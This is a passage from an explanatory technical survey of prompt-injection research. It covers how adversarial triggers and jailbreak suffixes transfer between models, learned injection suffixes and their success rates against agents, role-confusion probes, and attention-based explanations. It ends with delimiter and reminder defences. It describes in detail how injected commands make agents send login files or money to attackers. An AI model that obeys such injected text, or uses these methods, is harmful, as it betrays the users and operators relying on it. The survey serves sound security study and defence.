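In this literature, "universal" can mean that a trigger works with new payloads, in new tasks and surrounding text, or on new models. The 91% for Neural Exec was measured on new payloads and new prompts together, on the model used in the search.

Triggers found by search don't always transfer well to other models. The trigger built from random tokens for OpenChat did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other open models. A search that started from a handwritten trigger produced one that was slightly weaker on the model it was built for but transferred better, beating the handwritten triggers on the other open models by 170%. A plausible reason is that models respond to ordinary English in similar ways, whereas the effect of an unusual token combination may depend on the details of one model. However, a trigger built for Mistral-7B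 still outperformed the best handwritten trigger on five versions that other developers had fine-tuned, so a company that adapts an open model can't assume that triggers made for the original will no longer work.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claims of Zou and colleagues more widely, on 13 open models, and reported the trigger effect as well as the success rate. The triggers transferred inconsistently. Three models showed no average increase, and triggers built for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't work on the 13-billion version, or vice versa.

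How easily a model could be attacked depended on how its developers had made it safe. Six of the 13 models were trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. These models barely responded to triggers built on other models, and even triggers built directly on them often failed. On the larger Llama 2, such triggers raised the attack success rate by an average of 4 percentage points. Models that had only learned to imitate safe replies were much easier to attack, and most triggers built on them also worked for forbidden requests that weren't used in the search. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

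In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied what determines whether a jailbreak suffix built for one request works on others. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models and tested them on requests they weren't built for. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others.

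Three internal measurements based on the refusal direction predicted success better. This direction is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Requests that activated it weakly were easier to jailbreak. Suffixes worked better when they pushed the activity further away from refusal. A sideways shift, neither towards nor away from refusal, also mattered somewhat on some models.

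Both studies concern jailbreaks, so they are a weaker guide to injection, where there is no refusal for a trigger to suppress if the payload is something like the sea poem. They do show that a trigger can work on many requests without working on many models.

### Injections learned by trial and error

Agents are harder targets for gradient search. An attack usually succeeds only if the agent calls a particular tool with exactly the right details, such as the attacker's account number. Making the agent more likely to begin its response agreeably doesn't ensure this. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) cites results in which gradient search raised the success rate from 11.2% to 23.0% on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and from 6.7% to 20.2% on Gemma3-4B.

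Chen and colleagues' own method needs no access to the target's weights. A small language model writes suffixes, the program tries them on the agent, and reinforcement learning makes the small model more likely to produce suffixes like those that worked. At first nearly every suffix fails, which leaves little to learn from, so another language model judges whether each new suffix looks more promising than the best one so far. The method reached 42.5% and 35.0% on the two small models.

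They also tested commercial models on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The suffix follows a direct statement of the payload, so the first column below is close to a baseline without a trigger.

| Model | Direct instruction | Best of five handwritten triggers | Learned suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 4.0% | 20.5% | 48.0% |
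| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 1.2% | 5.7% | 12.6% |

The handwritten triggers were useless on GPT-5 nano, so testing only those would have made the model seem nearly immune. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran behind a provider's additional filter, so its figure reflects both the model and the filter.

The gap between the columns overstates what the learned wording contributes, because the program could make up to a few hundred attempts at each combination of task and payload. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. On the banking tasks, Chen and colleagues switched off both the learning and the judge and kept the best suggestion from the untrained writer. On GPT-4.1 nano, the weaker model, this still succeeded 90.5% of the time, against 97.7% for the full method, so repeated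 attempts were almost enough. On the stronger GPT-5 nano, the full method doubled the success rate from 17.4% to 36.6%.

Suffixes that had worked on GPT-5 nano were also tested on other models without further adjustment. In one test, the payload stayed the same while the banking task and the model changed. The attack succeeded in 45.0% of attempts on GPT-4o mini, 7.9% on GPT-4.1 nano and about 2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, both the payload and the task changed, and the attack succeeded in 55.8% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model can therefore look almost safe or badly exposed, depending on the combination tested. The second test had only eight combinations of task and payload, so its percentages are rough. Gemini also completed the user's own task in just 6.7% of runs in that test, compared with 50% without an attack, which a user might well notice.

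There is less evidence on newer systems. RSAC, which runs a large security conference, combined a Neural Exec with a second technique to make the model built into Apple's operating systems carry out a task the researchers chose. This doesn't show how well the trigger would have worked alone. *SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks through tampered tools, reports that triggers built on small open models remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Triggers that relied on structural patterns worked on more models than triggers that presented the model with a contradiction. This is consistent with Neural Exec, where some of the recurring elements also worked across models when a person reassembled them.

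*SEAL* also found that triggers built on Qwen worked well on Llama models, which were easier to attack, while those built on Llama did worse on Qwen. Ball and colleagues saw a similar imbalance with the roles reversed. Their Llama model was more resistant, and its suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. *SEAL* hypothesizes that a resistant model forces the search to find stronger triggers. But, as with Korgul and colleagues' handwritten injections, much of the imbalance could arise because a weak target is vulnerable to more triggers from any source. A fairer test would try triggers from a resistant model and a weak one on the same third model.

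## How a model infers who is speaking

Many trigger phrases are written to misrepresent who is speaking, either by saying that the text comes from the user or by imitating role tags. This should make no difference, because the chat software has already tagged the text with its real role.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model infers the source of text mainly from cues that anyone can fake, such as writing style, position in the input and plain statements about who is speaking. The genuine tag has much less influence. Text that sounds like the user therefore gains the authority that training gave the user. They call this role confusion.

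*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reliably identify the speaker from the special tokens that mark message boundaries in modern chat formats. Only the software can insert these tokens. If a web page spells out the same marker, the software splits it into ordinary tokens. The model therefore only has to look back to the last special token and read the role name beside it, which a two-layer network could do. But ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn this method. In normal conversations, short requests usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools, so guessing from the content gives the same answer as reading the role name. The results differ only when someone writes text that sounds like it came from a different source.

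### How the role probe works

Behaviour alone can't show which cue a model used. If it writes the poem, it may have mistaken the request for the user's, or recognised that the request came from the page and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity with a classifier they call a role probe.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the model, and it reflects both the token and the text before it. For each model, the researchers took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from large text collections and made five copies of each, one inside each kind of role tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant (the model's reply) and tool. They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded the hidden states of the passage's tokens, but not those of the tags. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from a token's hidden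 state.

The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each role. This gives each role a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does when the model picks a token. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three roles, that a token in the poem request scores 3.0 for user, 1.0 for tool and 0 for assistant. Then

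P(user | h) = e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^1.0 + e^0) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1.0) ≈ 84%

This probability is the token's Userness. An 84% score means that the token's hidden state closely resembles those of neutral text inside user tags. The score doesn't measure how likely the model is to obey. Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness work the same way, and researchers average each score over all the tokens in a passage.

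Identical content matters because tags and style go together in real conversations. A classifier trained on real conversations could do well just by recognising questions and requests. It would then give the poem request a high score for being a request, and that score would not show the effect of the tag. When the same passage appears under all five tags, the classifier cannot use its wording to tell which tag it has. Ye and colleagues also added filler text where needed, so that the classifier could not infer a passage's role from its position.

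The researchers accepted a probe only if it worked on real conversations, which it had never seen in training. One test used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the user's words averaged 74% Userness and the assistant's words 96% Assistantness. When the researchers removed every tag, the scores were 75% and 92%. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so the wording alone must have produced a similar internal state. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the assistant's words still averaged 92% Assistantness and 1% Userness.

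### User-style text inside tool tags

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human-written messages and had each model generate its own replies. They ran each conversation once with the correct tags and once entirely inside tool tags. If tags determined the inferred role, the Userness of the user's messages should have fallen to about zero in the second version.

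| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points, leaving it between 76% and 88%. Style outweighed the tag from the early layers onwards. But the tag did have some effect, since Toolness rose in all four models. The results show that the boundary between roles is weak compared with style. They don't support Ye and colleagues' stronger claim that the boundary doesn't exist inside the model.

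A whole conversation inside tool tags is an unusual input, because the back-and-forth suggests that a user is present. A web page with one hidden command has fewer of these cues. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a model's own reasoning can gain the trust the model normally gives that reasoning. The commands hidden in web pages for that experiment averaged 51.1% Userness, reflecting their style, and 32.5% Toolness, reflecting their tag. These two scores were much closer together than those for the whole conversation.

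Position has a similar effect on the system role, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the hundredth token. That message averaged about 5% Systemness, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. The model may have learned this shortcut in training, where system messages normally come first.

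### One command in 212 frames

These scores would matter little to a defender if they were unrelated to what the model does. To test whether they are related, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a Wikipedia article in which they had hidden a command to find a file of login details and send it to an outside server.

The researchers kept the command's wording fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the command came from, 42 copied message headers from the chat formats of other models, 67 varied the formatting of such headers, and 30 gave no information about the speaker. Each of 1,000 attempts combined a random template with one of ten articles. The researchers measured the average Userness of the command's tokens, excluding the template's.

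The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

Perhaps those templates were simply better triggers, and Userness added nothing to the prediction. Ye and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the odds of success. Taking templates that named the assistant as the baseline, they found

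log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

where Userness runs from 0 to 1. Among templates that name the same speaker, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 2.4). For a template that names the user, the formula gives a 47% chance of success at 20% Userness and 75% at 40%. The standard errors allow for the fact that many attempts shared a template.

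So Userness carries information beyond which speaker the template names. But the regression controls only for the named speaker. Two templates that both name the user can differ in layout, punctuation and resemblance to a real message header, and any of these could affect compliance directly.

The scores also predicted the outcome of some conflicts that involved no injection. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system message and the user's message had incompatible instructions, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict when the user's instruction would win. The ratio had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on the number of tokens. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the user won ranks above one where the user lost, so guessing gives 0.5.

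### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), ran a replication on gpt-oss-20b in 2026. The main results went in the same direction as the original ones but differed in size. Mogford then tried to find out whether the probe measures something the model acts on or something that merely accompanies the real cause. Mogford compared the second possibility to a thermometer, which can predict who is ill even though cooling it doesn't cure them.

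The first method was steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden states without changing the text. When Mogford steered the imitated-reasoning attack along the probe's direction, the role score changed but the attack's success hardly did. Steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had little effect, although it should have changed the outcome. The steering was evidently too weak to show whether the role score influences success or is only a symptom.

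The second method was patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. Reworded versions of the attacks mostly failed, and copying their hidden states into the runs of successful attacks cut the success rate from 75% to 25% on 16 test questions. A random disturbance of the same size lowered it as much, so the result doesn't show that role caused the drop.

Two other observations made Mogford lean towards the view that the signal the probe reads accompanies successful attacks but doesn't cause them. About 95% of the difference in the model's internal activations between the original and reworded attacks lay outside the directions the probe reads. The probe's score also stopped predicting success when Mogford compared only attacks written in the same style.

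Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, agreed that the probe's direction doesn't drive the model's behaviour. Ye described it as a downstream measurement of an internal role feature, and added that the team's own early steering results were not robust. On the second observation, Ye suggested that scores vary too little among attacks in the same style to predict much.

Ye's case for causation rests instead on the 212 templates, which work roughly like an instrumental variable in economics. An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes a suspected cause, letting researchers see whether the outcome changes too. The score is taken before the agent responds, so the response can't have influenced it. Any hidden third factor would have to change with the genuine tags when the text stays the same, respond to false claims about the speaker, and affect compliance. Ye argues that anything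 that does all three is either the inferred role or part of it.

An instrumental variable must affect the outcome only through the suspected cause, but an imitated message header may also suggest that the user's task is finished, as a fake completion does, or make the command stand out from the article. Either effect could increase compliance without changing the inferred role. The score may also track something broader, such as how strongly the model treats a passage as an instruction to act on. Ye would presumably count that as part of the role, but a defender might not, because a model could represent the source correctly and still obey.

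Steering has since worked better in small, informal tests on the same model. These tests used the difference between the model's internal representations of a command labelled as the user's and the same command labelled as a tool's. Shifting the representations of commands towards the user side made the agent comply more often than random shifts did. This strengthens the case that the inferred role affects compliance with ordinary injections, although changing the label may alter more than the inferred role.

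A linear probe can also miss information because it reads only the directions that best separated the tags on neutral text. The model may store the true source elsewhere, or in a form that no weighted sum can recover. This probe also ignores the tag tokens, which the model can still attend to when it writes its reply. A low Toolness score therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information in the tool tag. In a plain-language account of the work, Ye and colleagues add that user and assistant text separated clearly in every model they tested, but reasoning text often did not.

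How well a probe works also depends on its training material. Edelman and colleagues tried more than 100 settings for probes like these and kept the best, but the resulting probes still identified injections less well than probes trained on whole made-up conversations.

### How other models weigh the cues

Ye and colleagues probed four models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and used only the smallest in the template experiment. Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so outsiders can't probe the leading commercial models, but they can still test those models by examining their answers.

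Edelman and colleagues showed a model a conversation, picked a short snippet and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that the content suggested the wrong source. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added fake role markers. Misleading content rarely fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake markers. Style therefore doesn't dominate in every model, although it did in the four that were probed.

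The same researchers also asked models where injected passages came from. The models named the wrong source when an injection had succeeded and the right one otherwise. This supports the link between role confusion and obedience without relying on a linear probe. The link can be broken, though, because an attacker who expects the question can often get the model to answer correctly while the injection still works.

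Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to two newer open-weight models, measuring Systemness instead of Userness. They compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless inputs. On Qwen3.6-35B, Systemness separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for failed attacks. The gap was much smaller on Gemma 4 26B, where the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.76. On both models, a measure based on the model's attention tracked attack success more closely than Systemness did.

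The effect of position also varies between model families. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the text fixed and changing only how it was presented. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, Qwen 3 models mostly followed the later one, while the gpt-oss models were close to evenly split. So the high Systemness of early text in gpt-oss-20b doesn't show that every model favors early instructions.

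Laddha and colleagues also sent an operator's policy either as a real system message (for gpt-oss, the equivalent developer message) or as a user message with the same label. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it came as the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. They measured which instruction the models followed rather than which source the models inferred, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a message's authority comes from its genuine role.

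### Recognising the source or remembering the attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist the same injection, role perception and attack memorisation. With role perception, the model ignores the poem request because it comes from a web page, which has no authority to give instructions, while with attack memorisation it ignores the request because it resembles attacks from its training.

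If a model resists injected requests by recognising their source, rephrasing a request shouldn't help the attacker, because it still comes from the page. If the model relies on remembered attacks, its resistance should weaken as the wording moves away from the examples it has seen. The template experiment fits the second prediction better, since the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 70% while the command and its true source stayed the same. Ye and colleagues also cite late-2025 models that scored almost perfectly on fixed tests but failed nearly every time against people who could revise their attacks.

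A model might also resist an injected instruction without identifying its source or remembering an attack. It might ignore the poem request because a poem doesn't help with a summary, or refuse to send login details because that would be harmful whoever asked. A low success rate on harmful payloads is therefore weak evidence of how well the model perceives roles.

A more direct test is to send the same request once as a user message and once inside a tool result. A model that recognises the source should carry out the first and ignore the second. Edelman and colleagues made this comparison on the office tasks in AgentDojo, with injections that imitated the style and formatting of a user's message. Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's tasks 28.6% of the time when the user asked and 29.7% when the request came through a tool. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. The gap was larger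 for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The injected text in these tests could contain any characters, whereas some real tools would remove or alter the imitated markers.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 obeyed the imitation almost as often as they obeyed the user. Their refusals seem to have depended much more on the request than on its source. A reader who saw only the 29.7% figure might have concluded that Claude Opus 5 resisted most injections, when it refused the user about as often.

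Ye and colleagues argue that memorisation also hurts legitimate users, because a model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will be less likely to comply when its own user makes one. Role perception would let it follow the user's request and ignore the same request on a web page. Telling a model to watch for injections can help somewhat, but charlescye questions whether this improves role perception or just makes the model better at spotting suspicious text.

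"Memorisation" may be too narrow a word for what models learn. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist fake role markers. Each copy did very well on new injections of the kind it had trained against, so it had learned more than a list of phrases. But the copy trained on fake markers did not improve against misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content improved slightly against a few fake markers, reaching at most 36.2% accuracy, and did not improve against imitations of Qwen's own format.

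A two-layer model that the same researchers trained from scratch suggests why. It first identified the speaker from content. After training against misleading content, it switched to using the nearest role name at the start of a message, without learning to tell genuine markers from fake ones. It became highly accurate on misleading content but began accepting fake markers that it had previously resisted.

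## How attention moves from the user's task to the injected one

A model computes the first token of its reply from the hidden state of the last token in its input. In the lighthouse example, that last token comes after the user's request, the web page and the payload. Any of these can influence the reply only if information from it reaches the last token, which happens mainly through attention. The model may switch tasks because a trigger makes the last token draw more on the payload and less on the user's request.

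### How a head divides its attention

A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer has several attention heads. From every token's hidden state, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, including its own. Each comparison gives a score:

score of token j = (query of the current token · key of token j) / √d

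The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and d is the length of each list. Softmax then gives each token a weight equal to its e^(score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens scored. The head takes the weighted average of the tokens' values, and the model adds the result to the current token's hidden state. A token's key therefore affects how much weight it gets, and its value determines what information it passes on.

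The weights always add up to 1, so any weight a head places on the payload has to come from something else. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured what remains for the original instruction, I. For each head, they added up the weights that the last input token places on the instruction's tokens:

Attn(I) = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N

Here α₁ is the weight on the instruction's first token and N is the number of tokens in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction is "Summarise this page" and that e^(score) comes to 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 for its three tokens, 3 for the whole lighthouse page and 1 for the role tags. The total is 10, so for a clean page

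Attn(I) = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60

Now the attacker adds the request for a poem, which contributes 2 to the total. A trigger then raises the score of every token in that request by 1.6, which multiplies the request's contribution by about 5.

| Input | Total | Attn(I) | Weight on the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Page with payload | 12 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Page with payload and trigger | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

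The instruction loses half its weight even though its scores don't change. The example leaves out the weight on the trigger's tokens and assumes that the last token's query stays the same. In a real model, the query would also change after the first layer because the last token's hidden state would already contain some information from the payload.

### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues first looked for this shift in Llama 3 8B, using tasks from the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark. Certain attention heads put much more weight on the original instruction when the data were clean than when the data contained an attack, and the difference was clearest in the early and middle layers. During an attack, the weight moved to the injected instruction, a shift the researchers named the distraction effect.

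They also compared five attacks from that benchmark: the bare payload, the three handwritten triggers that Liu and colleagues had tested, and all three combined. For each attack, they summed Attn(I) over every head and layer. Attacks with higher success rates had lower sums. Hung and colleagues concluded from these results and the attention patterns that the separator, their term for any wording placed before the payload, helps move attention to the injected instruction.

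A longer trigger also takes some attention weight simply by adding tokens. But when Llama 3 was given the same instruction with data of different lengths, Attn(I) fell only slightly as the data grew. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although this test covered only the heads that respond most to attacks, while the comparison of the five attacks covered all heads.

Those responsive heads are rare, making up about 0.3% of all heads in Llama 3. To find them, the researchers gave the model 30 random sentences, with and without a simple override attack, and kept only the heads whose attention weight on the instruction was clearly higher without the attack. In a small Qwen 2 model, the heads with the largest differences were much the same across three datasets. Hung and colleagues built a detector on such heads, and it worked on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters,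 so the effect isn't limited to Llama.

All of this evidence is correlational. The main comparison was between clean and attacked inputs, not between attacks the model obeyed and those it ignored. A head might attend to the poem request because a request is unusual in an article about lighthouses, whether or not the model then obeys it. Even in the comparison of five attacks, a stronger trigger could have changed both attention and obedience without one causing the other.

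A large attention weight can also have no effect on the output. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal activity so that it wrote about a different topic from the one requested. The edited model attended to the requested topic more than usual. When the researchers blocked that attention, the model still wrote about the substituted topic every time, whereas the same block made the unedited model lose the requested topic. Researchers therefore have to change the attention to find out whether it affects obedience.

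### Blocking and shifting attention in an agent

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 90 AgentDojo cases on Qwen3.5-27B. The attack had succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. The researchers measured attention in the 16 of the model's 64 layers that compute weights as described above. The last token's weight on the payload was concentrated in layers 31 to 47, where a few heads gave much more weight to successful payloads than to failed ones. For the experiments, they chose the five measured layers in this range, which had the largest average difference between success and failure.

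The researchers then let the agent generate its response while they blocked the last token's attention to the payload, or raised or lowered the payload's attention scores before softmax. They changed the scores only in layers 31 to 47. They counted a case as reversed if the agent stopped making the attacker's tool call, or started making it.

| Intervention | Starting outcome | Cases reversed |
|---|---|---|
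| Attention blocked in layers 31–47 | Success | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| Attention blocked in layers 3–27 | Success | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Attention blocked in layers 51–63 | Success | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Payload scores lowered by 2 | Success | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Payload scores lowered by 10 | Success | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Payload scores raised by 1 | Failure | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Payload scores raised by 10 | Failure | 15 of 32 (47%) |

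Blocking the last token's direct access to the payload in the middle layers stopped about a third of the attacks that had otherwise succeeded, so those attacks depended on that access. The rest still succeeded, perhaps because other tokens or layers had already passed the information on.

The middle layers seem to matter most, since blocking five of them reversed nine cases, while blocking seven early layers reversed four. But these numbers are small. All three blocks used the same 28 cases, so the evidence for a difference would be strongest if the four early-layer reversals were all among the nine middle-layer ones. Even then, the five extra reversals would all be in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

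Blocking attention to the payload removes its content as well as its attention weight. An agent that can't read the attacker's account number can't send money to it, even if the balance of attention doesn't affect which task it chooses. The controls varied which layers were blocked but always blocked attention to the payload. Blocking an equal amount of attention to harmless text would have been a useful further control.

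Raising and lowering the scores comes closer to testing the amount of attention, because the payload stays readable unless the change is extreme. Lowering the scores by 2 would cut a payload's weight from 50% to about 12%, yet this reversed only two cases. Raising them by 10 would increase a payload's weight from 1% to more than 99%, but more than half of the failed attacks still failed. A change that large could itself derail the agent, because the last token would receive almost nothing from the user's request or the system message in those layers. Attention to the payload in these layers can change the outcome in some cases but isn't enough to determine it.

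Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold, above which the agent follows the payload. They cite the model's confidence, which was high in both successful and failed cases and low in partial ones, and a sharp change when they raised the payload's scores in the partial cases. The counts look more gradual. As the increase went from 0 to 1, 2, 5 and 10, the agent made the attacker's tool call in 0, 1, 2, 7 and 12 of the 30 partial cases. Each case may have its own threshold, but if so, the thresholds vary widely.

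### Swapping hidden states

Chen and colleagues also tested the last token's hidden state, using 28 pairs of runs in which one run had an early wording of the payload and the other had a late one. In the same five middle layers, they replaced the last token's hidden state in one run with the state from the other. Putting the early state into the late run changed 1 of the 28 outcomes, and the reverse swap changed 2. They concluded that the later wording had worked by redistributing attention, not by changing the model's internal representation. They also found that the average hidden states of successful and failed cases were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

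Hidden states that similar can still differ decisively. For example, if two hidden states share a component of length 10 and have +1.5 and −1.5 along one further direction, their cosine similarity is about 0.96, even though they have opposite signs along the direction that might decide the outcome.

The low reversal rates are also hard to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words they were told to avoid, gives the usual reasoning behind such swaps: if replacing part of the internal activity changes behaviour, that part is causally involved. But if behaviour doesn't change, the part may still be involved. After the swap, the payload was still in the input with its hidden states intact, so later layers and later tokens could read it again. And if both runs in a pair had ended the same way, there was no difference in outcome to transfer. Chen and colleagues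 don't report how many pairs combined a success with a failure, but across their whole AgentDojo test, 134 of the 165 successful attacks on this model had worked with the first wording.

Swaps had much larger effects in other studies. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the role of a customer service agent and sent them messages telling them to break it. When a model complied, they replaced the last token's hidden state in a late layer with the average state from attacks the model had resisted. At the most effective layer, this reversed 77% to 92% of the outcomes. On Qwen3-4B, replacing only what the attention heads added at that layer reversed about 21%, compared with about 90% for the full state. Earlier layers had already built up most of the signal.

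The method worked less well outside these controlled tests. Reversals fell to about 12% on more varied attacks from public collections, and Wen and colleagues could not control the outcome of agent runs by changing a single token. That may partly explain the low rates in the *IterInject* experiment.

But swaps can work in agent runs when the pairs are well matched. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, pairing runs that had the same user task but opposite outcomes. Swapping in the last token's state from a hijacked run made the attack succeed in 65.4% of the runs that had resisted it, compared with 6.1% for a random state from the same layer. The reverse swap cut the attack's success in the hijacked runs to 15.2%. A swap transfers everything in the state, including any tool choice the model has already made, so these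 results show that the last token's state carries the outcome by that point, but not what produced it.

In another test, Yu and colleagues found that the effect of editing one token could fade. Shifting the last token's state away from the pattern typical of hijacked runs reduced attack success from 84.4% to 31.3% at layer 20, but only to 54.2% at layer 24. Most of the difference came from runs with three or more steps. When they edited the whole tool result at layer 24, success fell to 32.3%. Attention to the markup around the tool result also increased between those layers. This is consistent with the model rereading the untrusted text, but the evidence is again only correlational.

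### How attention and perceived role could fit together

The attention explanation doesn't necessarily conflict with role confusion, because the two studies examined different tokens. Ye and colleagues applied their role probes to the payload's hidden states and found that successful payloads are represented more like the user's own text. Chen and colleagues attribute success to attention rather than representation, but they swapped the hidden state of the last token. The swap left the payload's hidden states unchanged, so it couldn't test whether those states matter.

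Attention also depends on representation, because a head computes queries and keys from hidden states. Suppose some heads have learned to find the user's request, so their queries match the keys of text that the model represents as the user's. A trigger that makes the poem request look more like the user's text would then change its keys, raise its scores and reduce the attention weight on the real request. In that case, perceived role would affect the reply through attention. This would also fit Gupta and Tembey's finding that a measure of attention tracked success more closely than a role score did, since a later step in a causal chain often predicts the outcome better than an earlier one.

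Changes in attention can also affect how the model distinguishes roles. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small gates that control how much each head of gpt-oss-20b attends to untrusted text. With the gates on, the Userness of injected text fell and the probes classified tool results more accurately. Training changed only the gates, so the difference must have come from attention. However, the probes for this model appear to have been trained with the gates on, so they may detect traces of the gating rather than an improvement in how the model distinguishes roles.

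Neither explanation has been shown to account for most successful injections. Yu and colleagues reduced attack success by 56 percentage points by editing the hidden states of the injected text, which supports a role for representation in general. But they found the direction for this edit by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones. In a larger set of messaging tasks, a direction that separated instructions from data left success near its 34.6% baseline, while one based on outcomes lowered it to 21.2%. The instructions and data both appeared in user messages, as commands to carry out or text to summarise, so this isn't a direct test of Userness.

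A more decisive experiment would change the perceived role while controlling attention. Researchers could take successful attacks and shift the payload's hidden states from the user side towards the tool side. They would run each attack twice, once letting attention respond and once fixing every head's attention weights at those from the original attack. If the shift stopped the attack only when attention could respond, perceived role would work through attention. If it stopped the attack in both runs, perceived role would also have an effect that doesn't depend on attention weights, perhaps through the payload's value vectors. The informal steering tests on gpt-oss-20b only let attention respond and never held it fixed.

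A third run would leave the payload's hidden states unchanged and impose the attention weights recorded after the shift. If the attack then failed, the change in attention would be enough to stop it. Random shifts of the same size would be the control. The researchers would need to edit every payload token throughout the agent's run and use a model with ordinary attention in every layer. In Qwen3.5-27B, information could still bypass the frozen weights through the 48 layers that lack ordinary attention.

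## Separating instructions from untrusted text

The easiest way to tell a model which text is untrusted is to label it in the prompt. A developer can put the lighthouse page in quotation marks and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. Labelling is the weakest form of input separation, which means keeping instructions and untrusted text distinguishable to the model. Stronger forms reserve tokens that outsiders can't write and train the model to respect them, or change how the network processes untrusted text.

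### Delimiters, reminders and spotlighting

A delimiter is text that marks where a passage begins or ends. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested delimiters and three other prompt-level measures on Llama-7B, a small open model from 2023. The attack was a fake completion that copied the application's delimiters, with an instruction to print a fixed phrase.

| Measure | Attack success rate |
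|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Quotation marks around the data | 85% |
| Warning before the data not to follow instructions in it | 83% |
| Worked example in which the model ignores an injection | 48% |
| User's task repeated after the data | 39% |

Repeating the task helped most, perhaps because the injected instruction no longer came last.

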